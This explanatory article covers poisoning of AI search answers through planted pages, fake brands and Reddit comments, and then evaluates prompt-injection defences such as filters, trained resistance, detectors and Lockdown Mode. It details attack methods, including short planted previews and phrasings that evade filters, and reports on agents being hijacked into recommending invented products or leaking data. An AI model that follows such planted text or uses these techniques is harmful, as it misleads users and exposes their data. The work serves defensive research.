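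Germain found the same method used where health or money was at stake. Gizmodo reports that a cannabis gummy brand's false claim that its product has no side effects appeared in AI answers. AI answers about hair-transplant clinics in Turkey and gold retirement accounts drew on press releases promoting the companies that the answers ranked highly.

### A deodorant that nobody makes

Deana Burke, a marketer and writer, ran a test closer to the camera review. She launched Morrowen, a deodorant brand with no actual product. MediaPost's *Phony Deodorant Brand Is Quickly Recommended By AI* (2026), citing Inc., reports her saying that she needed only a cheap web address, a site with three pages of copy and "a slop Substack article". She did not post about it on Reddit. The e-commerce vendor Dataiads says the project took eleven dollars and an hour's work.

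*Experiment on the AI recommendation shelf* reports that three weeks after the launch, ChatGPT with web search on named Morrowen in all four answers to questions about skin irritation from baking soda and magnesium, which some deodorants contain. It listed Morrowen first every time, once ahead of a real brand with clinical studies behind it. Morrowen did not appear in answers to 13 broader queries, such as those asking for "the best" deodorant. It also did not appear when web search was off, which indicates that ChatGPT got the name from a retrieved page and not from its training.

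Four answers are too few to prove much, and so are 13 misses. A brand that appeared in one in five general answers would still be absent from all 13 about one time in 18. But the split between narrow and general questions is what one would expect from the retrieval experiments.

MediaPost's summary says "other LLMs" also recommended the deodorant, but the fuller account reports that Claude and Gemini never named it. They may have shown good judgement, or their searches may never have found the site. *I Ran an AI Misinformation Experiment. Every Marketer Should See the Results*, a study by Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools, shows how easily these explanations can be confused. Ahrefs invented a paperweight brand called Xarumei, gave it a website and asked several assistants about it. Gemini and Google's AI Mode often refused to treat the brand as real because they couldn't find it,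 although Google had indexed the site a couple of weeks earlier. Claude ignored the site. ChatGPT used it and still answered 53 or 54 of 56 questions correctly, which is much better evidence of judgement.

Dataiads also points out that Google Shopping requires a product code, stock and a responsible seller, while an assistant can recommend a page with no inventory.

### Thirteen words in a Reddit thread

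Germain and Burke each had to get a new page into the search results. Zhang, Triedman and Shmatikov (2026), in *Deep-Research Agents Can Be Poisoned via User-Generated Content*, studied an attacker who adds a comment to a page that already appears there. The attack targets deep-research agents, which run many searches on one question and write a report with sources. Across 176 questions in 11 groups, on subjects like dating apps, restaurants and cancelling a broadband contract, these agents kept retrieving the same few Reddit threads and other user-written pages. An attacker can find such pages by running some related searches, without knowing what a given user will type.

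The researchers ran software between the agent and the search engine, so they put nothing on the live web. Whenever the search returned the chosen page without their intervention, the software added a short promotion for an invented product or business. They attacked three open-source agents, all running on GPT-4o-mini, a small model that was already old by 2026.

In the main test, an agent saw only a preview of about 25 words from each page, and the researchers added about 13 words to the preview of one page per group. For a question about Mexican food near Austin, they added a recommendation for a restaurant that does not exist, in words close to the user's own. In its report, the agent recommended the restaurant alongside real ones and cited the Reddit thread.

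| Agent | Received the planted text | Named the invented product or business, all runs | Named it, among runs that received the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Co-STORM | 60.6% | 30.7% | 50.6% |
| STORM | 76.2% | 37.1% | 48.6% |
| OmniThink | 57.4% | 21.7% | 37.8% |

The paper's abstract states that 38% to 51% of reports cite the planted text. In the detailed results, that range comes from the last column, which includes only runs in which the agent received the text. Across all runs, the invented name appeared in 22% to 37% of reports.

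Even those figures assume that the search engine's preview always includes the attacker's comment, because the software inserted the planted words every time. In practice, a search engine chooses which words of a long thread to preview and might never pick that comment. In a second test that avoided this assumption, the researchers added about 130 words, ten times the 13 words in the headlines, to the end of complete Reddit threads with a median length of about 1,000 words. They targeted three threads per group, and the invented name still appeared in 18% to 31% of all reports.

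Results also varied with the subject. Once exposed to the short text, Co-STORM named an invented roadside-assistance service in 67% of runs and STORM did so in 100%. For an invented cryptocurrency, the rates were only 30% and 0%. The researchers guess that models are less likely to accept unknown currencies. For weight-loss supplements, almost no user-written page came up for more than one question, so the attacker had no useful page to comment on.

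Zhang and colleagues did not attack ChatGPT or Google's AI search, although 404 Media's *It Is Trivially Easy to Use Reddit to Manipulate AI Search* presented their study as evidence about such tools. They did check which pages OpenAI's and Google's research agents cite. User-written pages made up 623 of 5,157 citations (12.1%) in Gemini Deep Research but only 3 of 748 in OpenAI Deep Research. Reddit comments therefore seem able to influence Gemini's reports. OpenAI's agent may read such pages without citing them, but the study doesn't show that it does.

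After a draft became public, moderators of Reddit communities on medical supplements acknowledged that people were already trying this. Zhang and colleagues then ran 460 questions adapted from such communities through Co-STORM. The agent received the planted text in 99 runs and named a nonexistent compound in 46 of those, or 10% of all runs. This rate was lower than in the main test, mostly because the questions were more varied and fewer led to a targeted page.

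### Generative engine optimization

People who post such comments for a living mostly regard the work as marketing. Generative engine optimization, or GEO, means writing web content so that AI search tools retrieve, summarise or cite it. Much GEO advice is sound. Zhang and colleagues mention earlier research in which quotations, statistics, references and an authoritative tone affected whether a source appeared in an answer. A camera maker is practising GEO whether the battery measurements it adds to a page are real or invented. Zhang and colleagues used a GEO prompt to write the passages they planted.

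In one popular form, a company publishes a list of the best products on its own site and ranks itself first. Germain recalls a study in which ChatGPT cited such a list about 44% of the time when asked for the best of something. The company may sincerely think its product is the best, and a reader who sees the list on the company's site can allow for bias.

BGR describes December 2025 research by Ahrefs in which blogs and online lists made up about 67% of ChatGPT's sources for recommendations. Nearly 80% of more than 1,000 cited posts were updated that year, and BGR concludes that recency mattered most. That conclusion would require knowing how many of the posts ChatGPT didn't cite were equally recent. Still, the report gives marketers a reason to keep changing the date on a page.

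Comments are harder still to classify. 404 Media names a company, RedRover, that advertises brand placements on Reddit explicitly meant to change AI search results. A paid recommendation can match a satisfied customer's word for word. Tingwei Zhang told 404 Media that a moderator can't very well forbid people to recommend a restaurant. Whether a comment is deceptive depends on who wrote it and whether it is true, and a model can't determine either from the text.

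*Google's Spam Update Now Reaches AI Answers. Enforcement Is Hard* (Southern, 2026) reports that Google's spam rules now cover attempts to manipulate AI answers in its search. Google says the wording only clarifies rules it already enforced, according to eWeek's *Google AI Search Manipulation Sparks New Spam Crackdown*. The rules also cover pages that repackage other sites' content without adding anything, though PPC Land's *Google spam policies now officially cover AI Overviews and AI Mode* notes that Google has often introduced a rule before it had systems to enforce it widely. Google is used to demoting spam sites, but a planted comment in a genuine Reddit thread is harder to handle because Google would have to demote everyone else's advice along with it.

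Schwartz (2026), in *John Mueller Says Eventually Systems Will Catch The AI Spam*, reports that in October 2026 Google's John Mueller advised against using such lists to rank in AI search because Google's systems would eventually catch up with them. The word "eventually" suggests that some of the lists were still working.

### Whether this is prompt injection

False claims and injected instructions can reasonably be treated as one problem. Either lets a stranger shape the user's answer with only a web page, and attackers can switch between them. Chen and colleagues tested models that ignored nearly every hidden instruction but often accepted a fake authority backed by supporting pages. A company that tested only for hidden instructions could therefore mistakenly call its product safe.

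The objection is that this failure and prompt injection have different causes. A model that never followed instructions from web pages would still have named Germain, because the user asked for a ranking and the only page on the subject supplied one. Separating instructions from data, the missing remedy for prompt injection, would not have helped. Harold Triedman told 404 Media that these systems are doing what they were trained to do, and that they "export their trust" to the volunteers who moderate Reddit and edit Wikipedia. His co-author Zhang said they treat a random Reddit comment and an article on a government website almost the same.

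Better judgement of sources would help, but it wouldn't eliminate injection. A model could correctly rank newspapers above blogs and still obey an instruction someone posted in the comments under a newspaper article. The signs of a good source also aren't hard to fake. Osmanovic Thunström, who was targeting chatbots' training data, explains in Scientific American's *This researcher made up a disease to test AI. It failed miserably* that she gave her invented disease a fake university and a fake researcher because universities rank highly as sources.

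A more useful test than grammar for identifying injected instructions is whether the text is meant to give the model a claim to weigh or to change the task the user set. The sentence about the Austin restaurant was in the imperative, but it advised diners where to eat, as restaurant reviews often do. A statement that AI assistants always list a certain camera first contains no command, but its author plainly hopes that a model will act on it.

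By that test, Germain's article, Burke's website and the Reddit comments are misinformation, and calling them prompt injection would lead engineers to the wrong fix. The label matters less to the person asking the question. BGR mentions reports that fraudsters got false contact details for real companies into Google's AI answers. Someone who calls a false number may lose as much money as a victim of a hidden instruction, and the page that misled them needs only a company's name and a phone number.

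## Tests of the defences

The developer of a search-enabled chatbot can filter search results to reduce the model's exposure to planted pages, train the model to be less likely to obey them, and restrict links and tools to limit the damage when both measures fail. Most of these defences target instructions, so they would do little about pages that contain only false claims.

### Filtering the search results

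SearchInject, which Zhou and colleagues published in November 2026, is a filter that works between the search and the model. It takes the 100 highest-ranked results for a query and scores each page on its relevance, on signs of search abuse such as repeated query terms, and on how closely its wording resembles an instruction. It then combines these into a risk score:

s = σ(b + β₁r + β₂a + β₃i + β₄ar + β₅ir)

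Here r is relevance, a is search abuse and i is resemblance to an instruction. The weights (b and the βs) come from training examples, and σ converts the total into a number between 0 and 1. The products ar and ir let the same suspicious wording count differently on a highly relevant page than on a marginally relevant one. The filter goes down the results in order, skips any page that scores above 0.974, and stops when it has kept ten pages.

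The researchers chose that cut-off so that the filter would withhold at most 0.5% of legitimate results in a calibration set. They tested the filter with 300 new queries on a collection of 5,183 scientific abstracts. For each query, they planted four versions of a page, each containing an instruction. One repeated the query's main words in its title, one opened with a summary written for the query, one copied a relevant abstract, and one had the query's words in its metadata.

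| Ranking method | Planted page in the top ten, no filter | With the filter | Honest results wrongly withheld |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 (keyword matching) | 94.1% | 15.8% | 0.59% |
| Latent semantic analysis (matching by related words) | 84.5% | 13.8% | 0.65% |
| A mixture of the two | 91.6% | 15.1% | 0.62% |

The filter hardly changed the ranking of honest results. A version that checked only for instructions left planted pages in the top ten 41.7% of the time. A version that checked only for search abuse removed them about as well as the full filter, but made the honest results much worse. These versions withheld different shares of honest pages, so the comparison can't show how much combining the two checks contributes.

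Some instructions got past the filter far more often than others. With the mixed ranking method, requests about sentiment that were phrased as questions still reached the top ten 50% of the time, and conversational requests 47.6% of the time. Someone planting a camera review could easily choose such wording.

Khodayari and colleagues found injected instructions on about 8 pages in a million. If search results contained the same share, the filter, with its error rate of 0.59%, would withhold about 5,900 harmless pages per million to catch about seven of those eight. The share could be much larger in results for a question that an attacker has targeted, and a chatbot can usually answer without any one harmless page. The loss may matter more to the page's publisher. Zhou and colleagues warn that a low average error rate can hide the repeated removal of a single publisher, such as a small camera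 shop whose pages happen to look like search spam.

The researchers wrote every planted page before the final test, and the filter had been developed with examples of all four types. They did not test the filter against an adaptive attacker, who would know how it works and rewrite the page to get past it.

An experiment tested whether the filter prevents hijacks. The filter removed the planted page in 83 of the 104 cases where one had reached the top five. Two small models, Qwen3-4B and Phi-4-mini, then answered with and without the filter. Neither produced a confirmed hijack even without it, so the experiment could not show whether the filter reduces compliance with planted instructions.

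*MINE*, another filter from November 2026, selects the passages within retrieved pages that are most relevant to the user's question and passes only those to the model. It does not try to recognise attacks and needs no examples of earlier ones, an advantage over detectors that do badly on attack styles missing from their training data.

A filter based on relevance should remove an instruction that has nothing to do with the user's question. A sentence telling assistants to recommend a particular camera is harder to filter out when the user has asked about that camera, because it is relevant to the question.

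### Marking retrieved text as untrusted

Once a page is in the context, the easiest defence is to warn the model about it. *INFUSE* (2026), a benchmark of injections against AI agents, includes several common forms of this defence. One puts the user's task in brackets at the start and, after every piece of outside text, adds a reminder to follow only that task. Another wraps each piece of text in labels naming its source. Microsoft combines firmly worded developer instructions with a technique called spotlighting, which sets untrusted text apart from the rest, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Pushes Back as Hackers Press AI Weak Spots*.

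Developers can add such markings without retraining the model, but they work only if the model follows them. The warning in Greshake and colleagues' GPT-4 application did not stop their attacks, and role confusion can make a model ignore a label. Converting a page to plain text also removes clues that an instruction is suspect.

The SearchInject follow-up tested prompts with and without a warning that the retrieved text was untrusted. There were no confirmed hijacks with either prompt, so the follow-up could not show that the warning helped. Accuracy on ordinary questions was about the same with and without the warning. Qwen3-4B answered 34 of 90 correctly with it and 36 without it, while Phi-4-mini answered 47 both times.

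INFUSE also includes a more drastic treatment, in which a model rewrites outside text as neutral, factual information before it reaches the agent. This should turn many commands into harmless descriptions. But the rewriting model also processes the planted text and might follow its instructions. Rewriting also leaves false claims in place, and it could change text that a user needs word for word, such as the terms of a camera's guarantee.

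### Training a model to rank its instructions

A model is more likely to respect a label if its developer has trained it to. OpenAI calls its research on this the instruction hierarchy, and aims for models to distinguish trusted instructions from untrusted ones. Zhou and colleagues mention two academic methods with the same purpose. StruQ combines training with structured queries, which keep the instruction and the data in separate parts of the input. SecAlign uses preference optimisation, which trains a model to favour one answer over another.

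Companies now also train models against automated attackers. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) describes a model built only to attack other models. OpenAI trained GPT-Red alongside a group of defending models, in scenarios where it might control a banner on a web page, the body of an email or the output of a tool. GPT-Red earned a reward when a defender failed, and defenders earned a reward for resisting the attack while still completing their original task, which discouraged them from refusing the task altogether. As the defenders improved, GPT-Red had to find new attacks.

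GPT-Red could break nearly every model OpenAI tested it on, up to and including GPT-5.5. In a recreation of a public red-teaming competition, it succeeded against GPT-5.1 in 84% of the scenarios, while human attackers succeeded in 13%. A model that withstands human testers may therefore still have many weaknesses that a better attacker could find.

OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6. The strongest version, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed on only 0.05% of GPT-Red's direct prompt injections. That figure does not cover indirect injections, the kind a web page would carry. For attacks through browsing and developer tools, OpenAI reports only that its latest model scored above 97% on several benchmarks. The company also reports that the training did not reduce the model's ordinary abilities or make it refuse legitimate requests more often.

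GPT-5.6 Sol did less well against attacks from outside OpenAI. In tests published by Anthropic, a competitor, single attacks from a collection by the security company Gray Swan succeeded against it 3.1% of the time. The two tests used different kinds of attack, which may explain part of the gap. OpenAI had also trained the model on GPT-Red's attacks, which gave it an advantage in OpenAI's own test.

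Zorz (2026), in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*, reports that training on more injection attacks left agents easier to hijack. A large collection may consist mostly of variations of one attack, from which the model learns little new.

Later figures also show a gap between direct and indirect attacks. OpenAI reported in October 2026 that GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, the kind a planted web page would use (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Its failure rate was nearly 300 times as high for indirect injections (2.87%) as for direct ones (0.01%).

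### Detectors on the way in and on the way out

A company can also run separate software that looks for attacks. Anthropic uses "probes" that inspect a tool's results before the model acts on them and flag text that looks like an injected instruction. In some products it adds "auto mode", which combines the probes with a classifier that blocks dangerous actions after the model has chosen them.

The quality of the detector matters. In late 2025, Anthropic tested its browser extension with an automated attacker that combined known techniques and had 100 attempts at each test environment. Without added safeguards, 8.0% of the attacks Claude Opus 4.5 encountered succeeded. The extension's original safeguards reduced this only to 7.6%, but improved ones reduced it to 1.4%.

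Anthropic reported a harder browser test in July 2026, in its system card (a public document on a model's tests) for Claude Opus 5. The test had 129 environments that the models had not seen in training, with attacks by professional red-teamers, people who attack a system in order to find its weaknesses. The attacker had ten attempts at each environment. These are the results for models that reasoned at length before acting:

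| Model | Successful attempts, no safeguards | Environments with at least one success | Successful attempts with auto mode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 31.5% | 81 of 129 | 0.08% |
| Claude Mythos 5 | 29.7% | 71 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 3.7% | 11 of 129 | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 0.93% | 9 of 129 | 0% |

The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* presents the zero successful attacks on Opus 5 as a sign that the problem may be solved. The result is impressive, especially since auto mode also stopped nearly every attack on the much weaker Opus 4.8, but the true success rate may still be above zero. If all 1,290 attempts were independent, the result would be compatible with a rate of up to about 0.2%. The ten attempts at each environment are probably not independent, and counting each environment as a single trial raises the upper limit to about 2.3%.

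Those limits apply only to attacks like the ones in the test. Anthropic describes its evaluation as adaptive but does not make clear whether the red-teamers revised their attacks against auto mode itself. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) reports that a commissioned test of auto mode in the company's programming assistant also recorded no successful attacks, but that Rehberger then succeeded there in roughly 60 to 80% of a small sample of attempts.

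Anthropic argues that an attack has to defeat the two layers of auto mode independently, because one checks incoming text and the other checks outgoing actions. If each layer missed 5% of attacks at random, only 0.25% would get past both. But an adaptive attacker would look for attacks that both layers miss, and an instruction that resembles part of the user's own task might get past both. The second layer also has no action to block if the attacker only wants the chatbot to praise a camera.

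A detector can also interrupt legitimate work, but the browser results include no figure for how often auto mode does this. SearchInject's results are more useful here because they show what legitimate pages lose.

### What the companies' figures measure

Each company chooses its own tests, so their figures are hard to compare. In 2026 the technology site VentureBeat compared the safety documents published by Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Meta and found that the companies used different benchmarks and published different kinds of document. The table gives the main recent results and their test conditions.

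| Test | Who ran it | Setting | Did the attacker adapt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser extension, late 2025 | Anthropic | Browsing | Yes, with 100 attempts per environment | Opus 4.5 with improved safeguards: 1.4% |
| Browser environments, July 2026 | Anthropic | Browsing | Yes, according to Anthropic, with ten attempts | Opus 5 with auto mode: 0% |
| GPT-Red, July 2026 | OpenAI | Direct injections | Yes | GPT-5.6 Sol: 0.05% |
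| Indirect-injection benchmarks, July 2026 | OpenAI | Browsing and developer tools | Not stated | Latest model: under 3% |
| Gray Swan's benchmark, early 2026 edition | Anthropic, using Gray Swan's attacks | Coding, computer use and other tools | No, the attacks were fixed | Within 15 attempts, Opus 5: 2.0%; GPT-5.6 Sol: 20.0% |

Anthropic selected its July browser environments so that the model always saw the attack. The test therefore measures whether the model obeys an attack it has seen, but not whether a search would have found the page. Gray Swan's scenarios involve stealing data, destroying it, taking over a system or making an unwanted payment. A chatbot could do well on all of them and still give slanted shopping advice. Chen and colleagues' experiment on recommendations is closer to the camera review.

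Success rates also depend on how many attempts the attacker gets. If each attempt had the same independent chance p of success, the chance of at least one success in k attempts would be

P(at least one) = 1 − (1 − p)^k

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that, on an earlier Gray Swan benchmark, a single strong attack broke through the model's safeguards 4.7% of the time. If each attempt had an independent 4.7% chance, attackers would succeed 38% of the time within ten attempts and 99% within 100. The measured rates were 33.6% and 63%, probably because some scenarios were easy to break while others resisted almost every attack. An attacker who can look for the weak scenarios will therefore do much better than the single-attempt rate suggests, but repeated attempts alone won't break every scenario.

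Opus 5's results in programming tasks were similarly uneven. The attacker had 200 attempts at each of 40 scenarios. When the model had no other safeguards, only 0.56% of attempts succeeded, but at least one succeeded in 13 of the scenarios. With probes, these figures fell to 0.18% and 4 scenarios. The attacker had refined its methods on earlier models, so one trained directly against Opus 5 might do better.

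Anthropic points out that real attackers usually don't know the system they are attacking, and that repeated attempts increase their risk of detection. This objection is fair for a company's private assistant but weaker for a consumer chatbot, because attackers can practise on it.

A model can also resist attacks in one setting and fail in another. Claude Mythos 5 resisted more than 99% of attempts in programming tasks, but almost 30% succeeded in the browser. VentureBeat reports that the older Opus 4.6 resisted all 200 attempts in a restricted coding environment. When it operated a computer through the screen, the attack success rate was 17.8% for a single attempt and 78.6% by the 200th. Safeguards reduced the second figure only to 57.1%. A good score on code or email is therefore weak evidence that a model will resist attacks in web search.

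### Independent and adaptive tests

Adaptive testing has broken many published defences, and Anthropic warns that testing against fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) separates adaptive from non-adaptive tests and uses several automated methods to generate attacks.

Public competitions open the tests to attackers whom no company has chosen. *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) analyses a large competition that Gray Swan ran with AI companies and the British and American governments' AI testing institutes. Participants had to hijack an agent without its user noticing. The 464 participants made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 models, and no model withstood them all.

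Gray Swan built its benchmark from 1,130 attacks from this competition that worked well across several models. Every model faces the same attacks, but a fixed set favours models released later, whose developers have had time to learn from it. The set puts Gemini 3.1 Pro at a disadvantage because it includes attacks that participants developed against that model during the competition, and Anthropic advises against comparing Gemini's result with the others.

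In late 2026, Gray Swan began publishing results for many developers in its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*. It keeps the test items private to keep them out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers succeeded within 15 attacks 2.3% of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5% against Gemini 4 Carbon, with Anthropic's models close behind. Against Nvidia's open model Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, they succeeded 94.3% of the time.

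The tracker uses version 2.0 of the injection benchmark, so Argon's 2.3% is not directly comparable with the 2.0% for Opus 5 on the earlier edition. Gray Swan also supplies testing tools to Anthropic, although it says it pays for its public evaluations itself and controls what it publishes. Its figures are still the best available for comparing companies, because Gray Swan, rather than the developers, runs the tests.

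The spread between 2.3% and 94.3% matters to anyone who builds a chatbot on an open model. A large company can add filters, probes and restrictions around its own model, but a small company that builds a search chatbot on an open model may have only the model's own resistance, and Nemotron has very little. Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, also told reporters that attackers increasingly use long passages resembling code, which models mistake for genuine instructions. This is another form of the role confusion that Ye and colleagues described.

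### Limits on links, tools and connections

The remaining defences are designed for cases where the model has already followed the page's instructions. Some check each action against the user's request. Zhou and colleagues mention Task Shield, which tests whether an action fits the task the user authorised, and AttriGuard, which tests what caused the model to call a tool. If a user asks for a summary of a camera review and the assistant tries to open the user's mailbox, either check could reasonably reject the action.

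Asking the user to confirm an action works in a similar way, and Zapier adopted it after Rehberger's demonstration in 2023. It helps most with rare and serious actions, such as sending money. People who have to approve every small step may stop reading the requests, and a user who trusts the assistant could approve a harmful action because the assistant describes it as routine. Confirmation does not help when the attack only makes the assistant give bad advice.

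Lockdown Mode, the optional ChatGPT setting that Check Point's researchers later bypassed, removes some actions altogether. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026), browsing in this mode uses only copies of pages that OpenAI has already stored. No live request leaves the company's network, so a planted page cannot make ChatGPT send private information to an attacker by opening a web address. The mode also turns off file downloads, Deep Research, Agent Mode (in which ChatGPT acts for the user), and images in answers, which Rehberger had used to leak conversations.

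OpenAI introduced the setting for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. The company says most users do not need it, so most conversations presumably take place without it. For features that remain on, OpenAI uses a milder measure, an "Elevated Risk" label with an explanation of what might go wrong, and users decide whether to use the feature.

Lockdown Mode is meant to stop data leaks. A stored copy of a web page still contains whatever its author wrote, including a hidden instruction to praise a camera. In Lockdown Mode, ChatGPT could read that copy and give the same slanted answer as before, but it could not read a page created after the copy was made.

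### Reducing the risk or limiting the damage

In its account of prompt injections, OpenAI calls resisting them "a hard, open problem", and The Decoder reports that the company admitted in December 2025 that it may never be fully solved. David C reached a similar conclusion. On this view, developers can make attacks rarer and harder to carry out but cannot rule them out, so they have to keep testing and repairing their defences. *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes how OpenAI did this for its browser, using an automated attacker to find weaknesses before criminals did.

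The alternative is to design the system so that a hijacked model cannot do much harm. Examples include Lockdown Mode and the rule that a model should lose its privileges after reading untrusted text. Microsoft's FIDES tracks where information came from and applies fixed rules to what an agent may do with it. These designs work regardless of how the attacker words the planted page. For example, a model that cannot connect to the attacker's server cannot send data there.

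These designs can still contain mistakes, as Check Point and Tenable showed with ChatGPT. But engineers can find and close a gap in a fixed rule, whereas a model trained to ignore one injected instruction may still follow a slightly different one.

A more serious objection is that useful assistants need the abilities these designs take away. Keeping strangers' web pages apart from private accounts would make an assistant safer, but the user would have to go back to doing some of the work.

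A fixed rule also cannot protect the recommendation itself. Developers can only reduce the risk, but even a partial reduction is valuable. In the earlier example of a million camera questions, a planted review altered 100 answers. A filter that lowered exposure as much as SearchInject did with keyword ranking would cut that to about 17, if the attacker did not adapt.

The same reduction helps less when an attacker is trying to steal someone's private email, because the attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. A fixed limit on where the assistant can send data therefore protects that person better than a lower failure rate.
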